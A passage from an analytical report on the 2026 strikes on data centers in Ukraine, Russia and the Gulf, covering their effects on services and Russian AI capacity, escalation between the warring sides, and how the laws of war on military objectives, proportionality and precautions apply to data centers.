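| July 2 | a key data center in Kyiv | disruption at several internet providers |
| Before September 17, and again by September 20 | BeMobile, Kyiv | temporary outages; most services moved to backup sites |
| September 17 | De Novo, Kyiv | damage to the building |
| September 23 | New-Telco and United DC, Kyiv | internet problems for about 100,000 households |
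| September 23 or 24 | Parkovy, Kyiv | permanent closure on October 1 |
| September 25 | Datagroup and Cosmonova, Kyiv | Cosmonova's data center destroyed; TV channels off the air |
| September 27 | Vodafone and Omega Telecom, Kyiv | unknown |
| Early October | UkrSibbank, Kyiv | unknown |
| Late November | MKM Telecom, location undisclosed | unknown |
| December 2 | a data center in Dnipro | unknown |

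Most of the weapons seem to have been drones, although one internet provider said a missile had hit Kyiv's central traffic exchange. A drone that struck a data center in a Kyiv business district killed four people in the area, according to a BBC report cited by Tom's Hardware. Sources give different dates for the attack on Parkovy, which RTVI describes as Ukraine's largest data center. EMPR's *Sberbank Data Center Attack Disrupts Services* reports that drones hit it twice on September 23, while RTVI dates the strike to September 24.

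Russia's defense ministry gave military reasons for its strikes, saying that New-Telco handled internet traffic for Ukraine's defense ministry and that United DC served the security agencies. It made a similar claim about the November strike on MKM Telecom. Fakti.bg's *Moscow Reports Strikes on Oil Facilities and a Data Center in Ukraine* reports that this strike was supposed to disrupt military logistics and communications. The ministry also said that Ukraine's forces had used the data center in Dnipro to process intelligence and satellite images, according to the Russian technology site CNews.

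No one has independently verified these claims. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, responded in September that the data centers carry warnings to civilians about missile and drone attacks, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia's latest target*. Both governments could be right about the same building, since a traffic exchange carries whatever its customers send.

### Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers

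Ukraine struck back in October. A senior official, quoted anonymously in a press report that the Armenian site Mitk.am republished, said the Ukrainians wanted to show Russia that they could do the same. President Zelensky also called the strikes a reciprocal response.

| Date in October 2026 | Site | Owner | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Sasovo | Yandex, Russia's largest internet company | large fire; site shut down |
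| 9 | Kaluga | Yandex | several modules out of operation |
| 11 | Vladimir | Yandex | whole site shut down |
| 14 | Balakovo | Sberbank, Russia's largest bank | damage to the building |
| 18 | near St. Petersburg | VK, which runs Russia's equivalent of Facebook | VK reports normal service |

The dates and most of the outages are from Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026), an Associated Press story. VK's statement is from CNews' *Украинские БПЛА ударили по дата-центру VK. Склад Ozon тоже атакован* (2026). TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026) reports that attacks in October also affected a site of Russia's tax service. The Ukrainian site LB.ua counts six hits on the twelve large data centers of Yandex, VK and Sberbank but names only the five regions in the table, so five is the safer number.

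It was unclear at first whether Ukraine had aimed at the data center in Sasovo, because it stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies Russia's defense industry (Kyiv Independent, *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*). Strikes on two more Yandex data centers in the next three days made an accident very unlikely. The Ukrainian manufacturer Fire Point removed any remaining doubt when it boasted that its FP-1 drones had hit Kaluga (Interfax-Ukraine, *Fire Point*, 2026) and then publicly told Sberbank that it was next.

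Sources disagree about whether the Sberbank site was working. The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia's largest Sberbank data center* describes it as under construction and due for completion in early 2027. Ukrainian analysts cited by EMPR said the first phase was already operating. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that construction was unfinished but the bank was already using some blocks, which reconciles the two accounts. The supercomputer planned for the site was not due until 2027.

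Alexander Vedyakhin, Sberbank's first deputy chairman, said all the bank's systems were running normally. Monitoring sites showed problems that day with Sberbank's AI chatbot GigaChat and its grocery service, but also at Yandex, VK and an unrelated bank, so some of the disruption may have been left over from the earlier strikes. Vedyakhin's statement is plausible at least for the main banking systems, because Sberbank had two older data centers in and near Moscow. The raid also damaged several homes in Balakovo and killed a woman.

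### Backups

The Yandex strikes caused far more disruption. People across Russia had trouble making payments, sending email, navigating and ordering taxis or food. Arbitration courts reportedly postponed hearings. Users in Armenia, Belarus, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Serbia also complained that they couldn't order a taxi through Yandex, according to LB.ua.

The Associated Press reports that Yandex had run drills for losing one of its six data centers (other sources count five). It then lost all or part of three data centers within four days. Planning for the loss of one site makes sense for accidents. If each of six sites had an independent 1 percent chance of failing in any week, three or more would fail in the same week about once in a thousand years. But an attacker can choose to hit several sites, and a drone that can reach one can probably reach another.

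The strikes of September 23 destroyed the Kyiv data center used by MiroHost, a Ukrainian web hosting company. The company's president, Oleksandr Olshansky, said that 90 to 95 percent of customers used infrastructure outside Ukraine and noticed nothing. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Scientific American* that MiroHost had prepared for an attack by reserving capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. That meant roughly doubling its computing capacity, which many customers of larger cloud companies are unwilling to pay for.

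Russian companies had less freedom to do this because Russian law requires them to store data in the country. Spare capacity was also limited. TechRadar, citing Kommersant, reports that Moscow had only about 50 megawatts of unused data center capacity, less than the 63-megawatt design capacity of Yandex's Kaluga site. Nearly 90 percent of the country's cloud resources were in use. President Putin ordered private data centers to reserve 10 percent of their capacity for services the government might choose, which would take up nearly all that was left. By November, some companies were looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus.

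Mediasat's *Ukrainian drones strike a Russian bank’s data center for the first time* (2026) puts the repair time at up to six months if there are no new attacks. Most experts the Associated Press consulted expected repairs to take months, if not years. Oleg Shakirov, who studies cyber policy, said nobody really knew how bad the damage was, but he inferred that it was considerable because two data centers were still offline about a week after the first strike.

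### Nets, jammers and underground sites

Martin argues that data centers are easy to attack because they are very large, they can't move, and their systems depend on each other. The Associated Press adds that a drone with a fairly light load of explosives can do lasting damage. The industry's security standards deal mostly with keeping intruders out of the building and include little about attacks from the air.

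On October 21 Russia's digital ministry sent companies recommendations for protecting data centers. TechRadar's *Ryssland vill kamouflera sina datacenter för att skydda dem mot bombningar* (2026) lists anti-drone nets, jammers, camouflage, blast protection for servers, power and cooling, and underground construction. The ministry divides data centers into three classes: K1 for strategic sites, K2 for economically important sites and K3 for individual companies' sites. An investment director told Kommersant that protection would add 5 to 10 percent to a site's cost, which was nothing compared with losing 87 percent of its value and months of work.

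He compares a cost that is certain with a loss that may never happen. Protection that costs 10 percent of a site's value pays for itself only if it lowers the chance of an 87 percent loss by at least 11.5 percentage points. If nets and screens halve that chance, they pay for themselves only at a site that would otherwise face a risk of at least 23 percent over its lifetime. After October, a risk that high was easy to believe for a large site within reach of Ukrainian drones but not for a small company's servers in Siberia, so it makes sense to treat the three classes differently.

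Nets and screens can help even if the drone explodes, because they can keep the explosion farther from the equipment. By the cube-root rule for blast, doubling the distance between an explosion and a transformer reduces the peak pressure on the transformer as much as cutting the charge to an eighth. Uptime Institute analyst Peter Judge, quoted by Stokel-Walker, suggests putting screens around generators and ventilation units. But a long-range drone is much heavier than the small ones that soldiers catch in nets at the front. Jammers don't work against drones that need no radio link, and aviation law in many countries forbids private companies to use jammers. Russia had already given Sberbank the right to repel drones itself.

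Olshansky doubts that physical protection is feasible in a war zone. No fire-suppression system can cope with a direct hit, and he considers putting data centers deep underground unrealistic. Some Russian legislators disagree, as does a vice president of the state telecom company Rostelecom, who wants a sort of doomsday vault for data, according to Veja's *Drones ucranianos atingem maior centro de dados da Rússia*. A vault might suit records that a country must not lose, but it would suit AI training much less because of the heat that training generates. Spreading the work over many small sites near users doesn't help with training either, as Mint (2026) notes.

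### What Russia's AI developers lost

Yandex's three supercomputers were all in data centers that Ukraine hit. The Russian site ServerNews places two of them in Sasovo and the third in Vladimir. UNN's *After "Yandex" — "Sberbank"* reports Fire Point's claim that all three had become unavailable. This is probably true, at least for the first days, because both sites had shut down. But the machines may only have lost power, and Yandex has not said whether any were destroyed. ServerNews reported on October 8 that the company could not confirm that the equipment in Sasovo was recoverable.

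The supercomputers ran on Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia can't easily replace because of Western sanctions. Mikhail Klimarev, head of the Internet Protection Society, an activist group, told the Associated Press that the strikes set Russia far behind in the AI race. Martin expects them to set back Russian AI but to have minimal effect on the global competition.

The two judgments are compatible, because Russia was already far behind before the strikes. Martin cites a university close to the Kremlin that estimated the gap at three to five years, while Sberbank's executives put it at six to nine months. The hardware supports the longer estimate. Kaluga's design capacity was about one-sixteenth of the computing power at Amazon's site in Indiana, and the A100 dates from 2020. Ukraine damaged a large part of Russia's AI capacity, but none of the sites it hit was close to producing superintelligence.

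### Did any attack reduce military use of AI?

There is no public evidence that any of these attacks made an army use less AI. After Iran hit the Amazon sites, US forces kept striking more than 300 targets a day in Iran through March. The software that helped select those targets either ran elsewhere or had a backup. Iran called the companies on its March list legitimate targets because of their links with Israel, but that does not show what their buildings did for any army.

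Russia's claims about Ukrainian data centers, if true, would be relevant because analyzing satellite images is a task for AI. But that work may have been moved from a data center to a server in Poland within hours. The channel Army TV had trouble broadcasting after the September 25 strikes, one of the few visible effects on anything military.

LB.ua asserts that Russian data centers coordinate military supplies and process intelligence, and that their loss caused chaos in the rear, but it gives no example. Zelensky suggested that the strikes had also reduced the activity of Russian bots on social media. Others soon disputed this, though LB.ua reports that Ukrainian analysts measured a decline. Even if the decline was real, attributing it to the drones would require comparing it with earlier fluctuations.

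This lack of evidence is only a weak sign that the attacks had little effect, because no army would announce that it had lost its targeting software. But there was little reason to expect a large effect, since most attack drones carry their own computers and an army can keep copies of its other software elsewhere.

An effect could still come later. The historian Phillips O'Brien argued in *How the War Was Won* (2015) that the Allies beat Germany and Japan largely by destroying equipment before it reached the battlefield, in factories and on the way to the front. By that reasoning, an effect would show up in what Russia's armed forces fail to get in 2027 because Yandex or Sberbank had no chips to develop it. Nobody could have measured that by December 2026, and it would happen only if the companies' AI mattered to the army.

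### How the two wars escalated

In both wars each side attacked the other's data centers, but the exchanges developed differently. Iran hit American-owned sites while the United States and Israel were already bombing it. The strike on the Bank Sepah site followed within two weeks. Iran then escalated in scope, at least in the targets it listed, with a much longer list that covered four countries and seven companies.

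Retaliation between Russia and Ukraine stayed in kind. Russia attacked at least nine commercial data centers in September, and Ukraine attacked five in October. The Ukrainian strikes did more damage, which Zelensky attributed to Russia's more centralized internet. Russia continued its attacks on data centers, but reports of them became rarer after early October, which could mean that the Ukrainian strikes deterred some. Russia may also have run out of good targets, since an employee of one of the damaged sites said in September that it had already hit all the largest data centers in Ukraine.

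The New York Times described the attacks as a new front in the economic war, according to UA.News' *The NYT reported on a new front in the economic war*. That description seems right. Russia had been bombing Ukraine's power grid for years, and Ukraine had attacked Russian refineries and then, from the summer, the warehouses of online retailers. Data centers were the next target and, like the earlier ones, are something both the army and the public need.

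Russia's government also reacted as one would expect after an attack on a warehouse. Investigators opened a terrorism case over Balakovo, and ministries began work on protection. Putin held an unannounced meeting on information security that day with the head of Sberbank present, and the Kremlin denied that the meeting was related to the attacks. There are no reports that Russia raised its nuclear alert level or threatened to use nuclear weapons over a data center.

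In November 2025 Vedyakhin, the same Sberbank executive, had said that AI was "like a nuclear project" and that countries with their own language models formed a new nuclear club (*New AI club to bestow nuclear-like power, says Russian tech boss*, The Straits Times). Eleven months later Ukraine bombed the site where his bank was building what was to be Russia's largest supercomputer, and he assured customers that services were normal. A bank has commercial reasons to sound calm, but the Kremlin also behaved as though it had lost useful buildings rather than something comparable to a nuclear project.

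In both wars, third states were harmed but did not join the fighting as a result. Iran's strikes on American companies did their damage in the UAE and Bahrain. Harding wants the US government to declare that it will view an attack on critical US companies' assets as an attack on the United States, and to respond with decisive force the first time this is tested. Such a promise might deter Iran, but it would also commit the United States to war with any country that damaged an American cloud site, even if it had been aiming at something nearby.

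Russia can hit MiroHost's reserve servers abroad with missiles only by attacking a NATO member, and Ukraine would have to attack Kazakhstan or Belarus to hit some future Russian ones. So far both sides seem to have bombed only each other's territory. A national border is the kind of conspicuous limit that Schelling thought enemies could observe without an agreement. Moving data across a border protects it better than a net does, but a government determined to destroy the data would have to widen the war.

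### Two nuclear powers

These attacks are weak evidence of what would happen if the United States struck a Chinese AI project or China struck an American one. The biggest danger of such a strike is that it would start a war, and in all the 2026 cases the war had already started. Another drone raid on a country that is raided every week is a much smaller escalation than a first missile strike on Indiana would be.

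The stakes were also lower. Nobody believed that Yandex was about to gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, so Russia had no reason to defend its data centers as it would its nuclear forces. No nuclear power struck another's territory. Ukraine and Iran have no nuclear weapons, and the American-owned sites that Iran hit were in the Gulf.

Russia's restraint after October is the most relevant evidence, because Russia is a nuclear power that lost important data centers on its own soil. But five strikes are too few to show that the risk is small. If each strike had an independent 45 percent chance of provoking a drastic response, there would still be about a 5 percent chance that none of the five did. At a risk of 7.5 percent per strike, the limit in the earlier example of a strike on a rival's AI project, that chance would be about two in three. The record is consistent with either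 figure, and with a risk close to zero.

The 2026 attacks show that a few drones can stop a data center, perhaps for months, and that even a wealthy owner may not be ready to lose several at once. The American and Chinese sites that matter most for AI are much bigger and lie far from any front, though Ukraine's raid on Russian air bases in 2025 showed that distance doesn't protect a target if agents can park a truck carrying drones nearby. A government could reasonably conclude from the 2026 attacks that attacking an AI project is easier than it had thought, but it would have learned almost nothing about how a nuclear-armed victim would respond.

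## 2026: when the laws of war allow an attack on a data center

Iran, Russia and Ukraine all gave military reasons for bombing data centers in 2026. The laws of war require more than a military reason. The building must be a military objective, the attacker must take precautions to spare civilians, and the harm it still expects to cause them must not be excessive. A strike that fails any of these requirements is unlawful, even if the country that ordered it is defending itself.

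### What makes a data center a military objective

The definition comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine have joined the protocol, while the United States, Israel and Iran have not. All states nonetheless accept the definition, according to *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a March 2026 analysis on Just Security, an American website about law and national security.

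An object is a military objective only if it meets two conditions. It must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, use or purpose, and destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An object that fails either condition is civilian, and armed forces may not attack it.

The law professor Michael Schmitt explains in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, a July 2026 Just Security guide, that there is no third category besides civilian objects and military objectives, and no agreed list of civilian buildings. Calling a data center "critical" or "essential" therefore has no effect on this part of the test. An attacker must also judge each site separately, and can't declare a country's whole internet industry a military objective and then bomb any part of it.

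Some objects, such as tanks, are military objectives by nature, even when parked in a garage. A data center usually isn't one by nature unless it is an integral part of military infrastructure, according to *Dual-Purpose Objects*, from the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy. Location could matter in a few cases, such as that of a data center inside a secure military area, an example from Moffet and Travers's *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*. Most cases depend on what the building does now (its use) or what the enemy intends to do with it (its purpose).

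The threshold for military use is fairly low, and a data center contributes effectively to military action if it stores intelligence, supports the planning of operations or runs AI for an army. But the building itself has to serve the army. The Intercept (2026) asked whether the servers of companies that work closely with armed forces are lawful targets. According to Just Security, a contract alone is not enough to make them so. Amazon's work for the Pentagon doesn't make every Amazon building a target, and Iran could not lawfully attack the offices on its March list just because their owners had links with Israel.

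Purpose is easier to abuse because it concerns the future. Schmitt writes that the attacker needs evidence reliable enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the enemy will use the object for military ends. Worst-case assumptions aren't enough, and neither is the possibility that the object could be converted to military use. At the Sberbank site at Balakovo, construction was still going on and the supercomputer was not due until 2027. Ukraine would need evidence that Russia's armed forces were going to use that machine or were already using the finished part of the site, not just that a supercomputer can help design drones.

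The military advantage has to be definite, meaning concrete and perceptible rather than hypothetical, and it has to exist at the time of the attack. Suppose a company trained a targeting model in one data center last year and the army now runs it in another. Just Security concludes that the past training does not make the first building a lawful target. Destroying it would not take the model away from the army. If the company still retrains the model there, or plans to, the building can qualify.

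### Supporting a war economy

A data center can help a country at war just by making money. The US government holds that objects that sustain an enemy's ability to fight can be military objectives. The usual example is oil for export, because the revenue pays for weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the “War-Sustaining” Debate* applies the debate over this view to Ukraine's campaign against Russian oil sites.

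On the American view, Ukraine might argue that Yandex and Sberbank are lawful targets because they pay taxes and keep the Russian economy running. Most states and commentators reject that view. Schmitt does too, because almost every productive business in a country at war helps sustain the war in this sense. There is also good reason to doubt that the military advantage is definite, since the link between burning a data center and having fewer shells at the front runs through markets, budgets and procurement decisions, any of which could break it.

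The best argument for the American view is that the side that can keep paying for a long war often wins it. A tribunal ruling on claims from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia wrote that few military advantages are more evident than "effective pressure to end an armed conflict". Schmitt objects that this reasoning removes the word "military" from the definition. He seems right, since bombing homes can also put pressure on a government.

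The data center linked to Bank Sepah in Tehran is a harder case, because its military salary records connected it to the armed forces much more closely than tax revenue would. Just Security uses personnel records as an example of data that does not contribute to military action, but its example involves civilian employees such as park rangers. Soldiers' pay is closer to military supplies. But soldiers can fight for weeks without being paid, so it is debatable whether delaying their pay gives the attacker a definite military advantage. Moffet and Travers think there is too little information to judge the strikes on Tehran's data centers, but they also think such strikes risk being indiscriminate.

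### Doubt about use

An attacker who isn't sure whether an army uses a building should treat the building as civilian. This is the prevailing view and the position in the US Defense Department's manual on the laws of war. Suppose intelligence officers know that an army rents space in one of ten data centers around a city, but not which one. The attacker may not bomb one at random, let alone all ten.

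The laws of war set no fixed percentage for how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. According to Just Security, the certainty required depends on the target's value, the strike's chance of success and the harm to civilians if the attacker is wrong. A mistake about a data center can disrupt a whole country, so an attacker should have better evidence before striking one than before striking an isolated warehouse.

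### Buildings with civilian and military users

When a data center serves both civilians and an army, the attacker also has to decide what the target is. The Lieber Institute argues that the attacker should assess the building, the servers and the data separately, rather than treat the data center as a single object. Under the prevailing view, however, the whole building becomes a military objective once an army uses even a small part of it for military action.

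Separate structures are judged separately, even if they share a fence. Schmitt gives the example of a fuel depot where the army uses only some of the storage tanks. Only those tanks can be targets. He would apply the same rule inside a building if the attacker can identify the military part and hit it alone, though he acknowledges that this is a minority view.

States also disagree about whether damage to the civilian part of a building counts as civilian damage. The United States and Israel hold that it doesn't if nobody can attack the military part without damaging the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, holds that it still does. The dispute concerns only property, and everyone agrees that harm to civilians inside the building counts.

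Moffet and Travers go further than the ICRC. They argue that bombing a mixed data center may be indiscriminate in itself, because a bomb's effects can't be limited to the army's servers. They rely on the Tallinn Manual, an influential expert guide to how international law applies to cyber operations. As they read it, a cyberattack that damages a mostly civilian data center to reach military servers is unlawful if a narrower one would work. That doesn't settle what an attacker may do when no narrower attack is available. If every such attack were unlawful, an army could make its servers immune from attack by renting space next to a hospital's servers. The ICRC's position avoids this result while still taking harm to the hospital into account.

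### Harm that counts, and harm that doesn't

For proportionality, civilian harm means death or injury to civilians and damage to civilian objects. It includes reverberating effects, the indirect harm that follows from damage to an object, if the attacker could reasonably foresee them. These could include illness after a power cut stops a water-treatment plant, or deaths in a hospital that loses access to its patients' records.

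Inconvenience to civilians doesn't count when judging whether an attack is proportionate. Just Security writes that Dubai residents' loss of access to their bank data would matter only if it led to a physical consequence, such as severe hunger. Lawyers have not settled whether the loss of a service counts without any physical harm. Most of the disruption after the Yandex strikes, such as failed payments and missing taxis, might therefore count for little or nothing. This approach is poorly suited to buildings whose destruction mainly causes such disruption, although a rule that counted every inconvenience would forbid almost any attack.

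Some of the effects in 2026 were more serious. DIESL's *Data centre warfare* (2026), from a research group led by a professor at Aalto University and Oxford, reports that the outages in Russia affected glucose monitors, which people with diabetes use to avoid dangerous blood sugar levels. In Ukraine, data centers carry warnings of incoming missiles. Deaths among people who didn't reach a shelter because the warnings had stopped would be a much stronger objection to an attack than the loss of internet access in 100,000 households.

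Such effects are hard to foresee because operators rarely reveal whose data a building holds. An attacker can't know, for example, that one server runs a glucose app. But after the Amazon strikes, a commander could hardly claim that he didn't expect fire, water damage and the failure of unrelated services. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies publicize the civilian nature of their sites and the harm an attack could cause. An attacker who had received that information could not easily call the harm unforeseeable.

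### Whether data is an object

Malware can erase everything on a data center's servers without damaging the machines. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2024) counts more than 15 types of data-destroying software that Russian attackers have used in the war. Whether such an attack damages a civilian object depends on whether data counts as an object. The treaty doesn't settle this, because it defines civilian objects only as objects that are not military objectives.

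If data is an object, wiping a hospital's only copy of its patient records damages a civilian object, and the attacker must count that damage even if no patient dies. If data is not an object, the attacker must count only the effects on patients. CCDCOE's *Military objectives*, from a NATO-accredited cyber defense center in Estonia, notes a related disagreement over whether an operation that only manipulates data is legally an "attack".

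The dispute over whether data is an object also affects bombing. Mint's *Decoded* distinguishes restoring a service from recovering its data, which Amazon could not do for data held only at two of its sites. On the narrow view, that data is not an object, only the ruined machines would count as damage to objects. That seems wrong when the only copy of something important is lost. But treating data as an object could also make more things lawful targets. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), raises the possibility that data in a shared building could itself be a military objective, which an attacker could destroy by damaging the building.

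### Precautions in attack

Even a proportionate attack is unlawful if the attacker neglected a feasible way to cause less harm. Hitting a data center before dawn might spare staff, for example. Just Security suggests that an attacker could use a cyber operation to cut off the army's access to its data, or disable particular servers, if this would achieve the same result as bombing.

Warnings are less useful for a data center than for an apartment block. A day's notice would let hospitals and banks copy their records elsewhere, but the army could do the same, which might leave nothing to gain from the attack. A warning too short for the army to copy its records may still give the staff time to leave the building.

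The civilian technicians inside can lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Hickey and colleagues list the ICRC's three requirements: the act must be likely to cause military harm or hurt protected people, must cause that harm directly, and must be specifically designed to help one side against the other. Repairing the cooling in a shared building probably doesn't qualify. An enemy could make a stronger case against an engineer adjusting a model to find targets for a raid that night.

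### A site with twenty halls

Suppose a data center has twenty halls of equal size. An army leases one for its targeting software, and the other nineteen hold hospital and bank records. The attacker has good intelligence about which hall the army leases.

The army's hall contributes effectively to military action, so it meets the first part of the definition. If each hall is a separate building, the other nineteen are civilian. If all twenty are under one roof, the whole building is a military objective under the prevailing view, and the attack must meet the requirements of proportionality and precaution.

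Suppose the army uses the software to select 240 targets a day and could select none without it. Losing the software for two weeks would then mean 3,360 fewer targets. (The real number would be lower, because analysts could find some targets by hand.) If the work moves to another data center within six minutes, the army loses one target. Suppose also that destroying the whole building would be expected to kill 20 hospital patients through delays and mistakes, while a strike on the army's hall alone would harm no civilians.

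| | Army loses the software for two weeks | Army's work moves within six minutes |
|---|---|---|
| The hall can be hit alone | Probably lawful | Probably lawful, though hardly worth a missile |
| The whole building would burn | Disputed | Probably unlawful |

No treaty sets the number of civilian deaths that a given military advantage can justify. Most commanders would consider 20 civilian deaths excessive for delaying one strike by six minutes. They might decide differently if the attack would prevent thousands of strikes on their own side, or if the delay came in the middle of an assault.

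UNIDIR writes that an attacker must assess the advantage regardless of backups. This makes sense for deciding whether the hall is a military objective, since an army could otherwise protect every server by renting a second one. It makes much less sense for proportionality, because a six-minute disruption would then count the same as a two-week one. Just Security more sensibly separates the two questions. It argues that the strike still offers a definite advantage if the data exists elsewhere, but that the advantage is small and justifies only a small amount of civilian harm.

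The answer in the table's disputed box depends partly on who is judging. Under the American and Israeli view, the attacker must count the 20 patients expected to die and any people in or near the building, but not the civilian servers destroyed in nineteen halls. Under the ICRC's view, the attacker must count those servers too. If data is legally an object, the attacker must also count any records without a copy elsewhere. Backups reduce both the harm to civilians and the benefit to the attacker. If the hospitals could restore their records within minutes, the expected deaths might fall from 20 to nearly none, and the case that the attack is lawful would be much stronger.

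Hitting one hall alone is also difficult. If the halls share outdoor cooling equipment and generators, a strike on that equipment would stop all twenty. Fire could spread, and water from the fire-suppression system could ruin servers next door, as it did at Amazon's sites. The attacker has to judge whether it can hit one hall without harming the others. If it can use a cyber operation to cut off the army's account instead, it has to consider doing so.

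### The Amazon strikes

Iran's attacks on the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain started an armed conflict with both countries, so the laws of war applied even to the first drones. Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards struck the data centers "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Taken literally, this means Iran didn't know what the buildings did, which an attacker has to establish before a strike.

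According to Hickey and colleagues, Iran also argued more specifically that the US military had used the data centers to host systems for analyzing intelligence and simulating wars. If that was true and Iran had good evidence for it, the buildings could have been military objectives. Buzatu (2026) likewise argues in *Bombing Clouds* that commercial data centers supporting military AI may be military objectives in some circumstances.

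No public evidence supports the claim about these buildings. Just Security considers it unlikely that the US military kept its most sensitive work there, because US military rules generally require cloud contractors to store military data inside the United States or on military premises unless they have special authorization. If US forces used the sites at all, they more likely ran AI there than stored data, since a nearby server returns answers faster than one across an ocean. Other armed forces in the war could also have used the sites.

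Just Security concludes that the strikes were unlawful if no army was using the sites or almost certain to use them, but that outsiders can't judge this definitively. Moffet and Travers consider the strikes likely war crimes. Just Security's more cautious conclusion is easier to defend, because Iran could have had intelligence it didn't publish. But Iran's own explanation counts heavily against it, and it should have treated the buildings as civilian if it was in doubt.

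The damage to the data center in Bahrain may need to be judged separately, because reports suggest that the drone hit something nearby. If Iran was aiming at a different target, the legality of the strike depends on that target, and the damage to the data center counts as civilian harm in the proportionality test.

### What Russia and Ukraine claimed

Russia named military users for several of the data centers it hit. Besides its claims about New-Telco and United DC, it said that Ukrainian military intelligence used the Datagroup site, according to Tom's Hardware. In *Russia Strikes Data Centers to Cripple Digital Backbone of Ukraine’s Military Command* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik relays the defense ministry's claim that BeMobile and Parkovy processed and transmitted data for Ukraine's army.

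These claims are relevant because they concern the use of particular buildings. If true, they probably satisfy the first part of the definition. They don't show how much destroying each building would hinder Ukraine's forces, or whether Russia considered the missile warnings that passed through the same networks. A retired colonel told Sputnik that strikes on sites such as De Novo were meant to disrupt the infrastructure supporting the state, the military and the economy. Of those aims, only disrupting the military could count toward a military advantage.

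Foreign Minister Sybiha replied that the data centers were crucial civilian infrastructure and not a military target. A building can be crucial to civilians and still be a military objective, but an attack on it could be disproportionate if its loss would foreseeably get people killed.

Ukraine said less about how Russia's armed forces used the buildings it hit. Fakti.bg's *Data Center Strikes*, which republishes a *Politico* story, says that the strikes aimed to disrupt military planning and communications. A senior official told *Politico* anonymously that they were also meant to show Russia that Ukraine could do the same to it, which is not a military advantage. Joseph Jarnecki of the Royal United Services Institute thought that the attacks likely violated the laws of war. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia* reports the view of another expert,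 Kubo Mačák, that a data center might be a lawful target if it stored military intelligence or powered military AI, but not if it only hosted bots or propaganda accounts.

Ukraine needs a separate military justification for each data center, so three strikes on one company's sites within four days also raise the question of whether it was targeting the individual sites or the whole company. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* argues that Ukraine's earlier campaign against an online retailer seemed to target the whole enterprise, because operations against the retailer's payment systems and contact centers were announced as part of the same campaign as the strikes on its warehouses. The drone manufacturer Fire Point boasted that Sberbank was next, which fits that pattern but is weak evidence of what military planners had concluded.

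*Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines the justifications that both governments gave. According to ANNA News, a partisan Russian outlet, the paper found that Ukraine had not confirmed any military use of the sites, so its attacks may have broken the law. ANNA News has an interest in stressing Ukraine's failings, but the conclusion is consistent with Schmitt's earlier writing. A strike can be lawful without a public explanation, because the legal test is what the commander reasonably believed, and states don't have to publish their intelligence. But without an explanation, outsiders have no reason to think the strike was lawful.

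### Whether retaliation is a justification

President Zelensky called the strikes reciprocal. Retaliation does not justify attacking a civilian data center, because Additional Protocol I, which both Ukraine and Russia have joined, forbids reprisals against civilian objects. A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act meant to force an enemy to stop breaking the law. If a Yandex site was a military objective, Ukraine could attack it whatever its motive and did not need to justify the attack as retaliation.

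The rules are less strict for states outside the protocol. The United States disputes that customary law bans all reprisals against civilian objects. Even under customary law, the victim must first demand that the enemy stop, try other means and give a warning. A very senior official has to authorize the reprisal, which must be proportionate and directed at the state that broke the law. Schmitt uses the example of Iran attacking Kuwait for something the United States did, which is not a reprisal in the legal sense. The same reasoning applies to Iran's strikes on the UAE, because American ownership of the servers doesn't make the UAE responsible for American conduct.

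### What the defender must do

The defender must also take all feasible precautions to protect its own civilians from attacks, which may mean keeping military data apart from civilian data. Klonowska and Schmitt stress in *Data Centers at War* (2026) that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers and how to protect them may determine the risk civilians face in a war.

An army's safest choice is to use its own buildings. South Korea built a dedicated data center for its armed forces, and when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian services were not affected. An army that needs a cloud company can ask for separate premises. Amazon offers the Pentagon portable data centers that keep military data apart from everyone else's. If an army must share a building, Just Security suggests at least avoiding those that support health care or banking. The army in the twenty-halls example could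 have rented space beside a video-streaming service instead of a hospital.

Governments have a lot of discretion in deciding what is "feasible" because they may take military success into account. Israel argues that large technology companies offer computing power it could not get from state-owned data centers alone. Hickey and colleagues add that companies usually separate military and civilian customers only by software, on the same machines, and that stricter separation may not be possible at present. Software can keep a bank from reading an army's files, but a missile that hits the machines they share can destroy the data of both.

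Moffet and Travers are less forgiving. They compare a shared data center to a munitions factory in a residential area and ask whether armies are using civilians as a digital shield. The comparison is fair where a government had a real choice of building, but weaker where an officer bought an ordinary cloud service without being told which building it would run in. In either case, the attacker still has its own duties toward civilians, even if the defender failed to separate its data.

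An army that runs its targeting software in a data center can make the building a military objective. SMEX, a digital-rights group based in Lebanon, says data centers should not be lawful targets, which is too broad as a general description of current law. SMEX seems to recognize this, since it wants a clear firewall between civilian and military uses to keep data centers from becoming lawful targets in future, and it accepts that the balance between civilian harm and military advantage may change. Its director compares data centers to the electric grid, but parts of a grid can also be military objectives. The firewall is the more persuasive part of the proposal, because a data center with no military users would already be protected from attack.

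### Whether the nuclear comparison changes the test

If advanced AI were like a nuclear weapon, destroying it would seem to bring an enormous military advantage. Under the rule of proportionality, commanders must weigh civilian harm against military advantage, so a commander who accepted the comparison could argue for strikes that would be clearly disproportionate against an ordinary data center.

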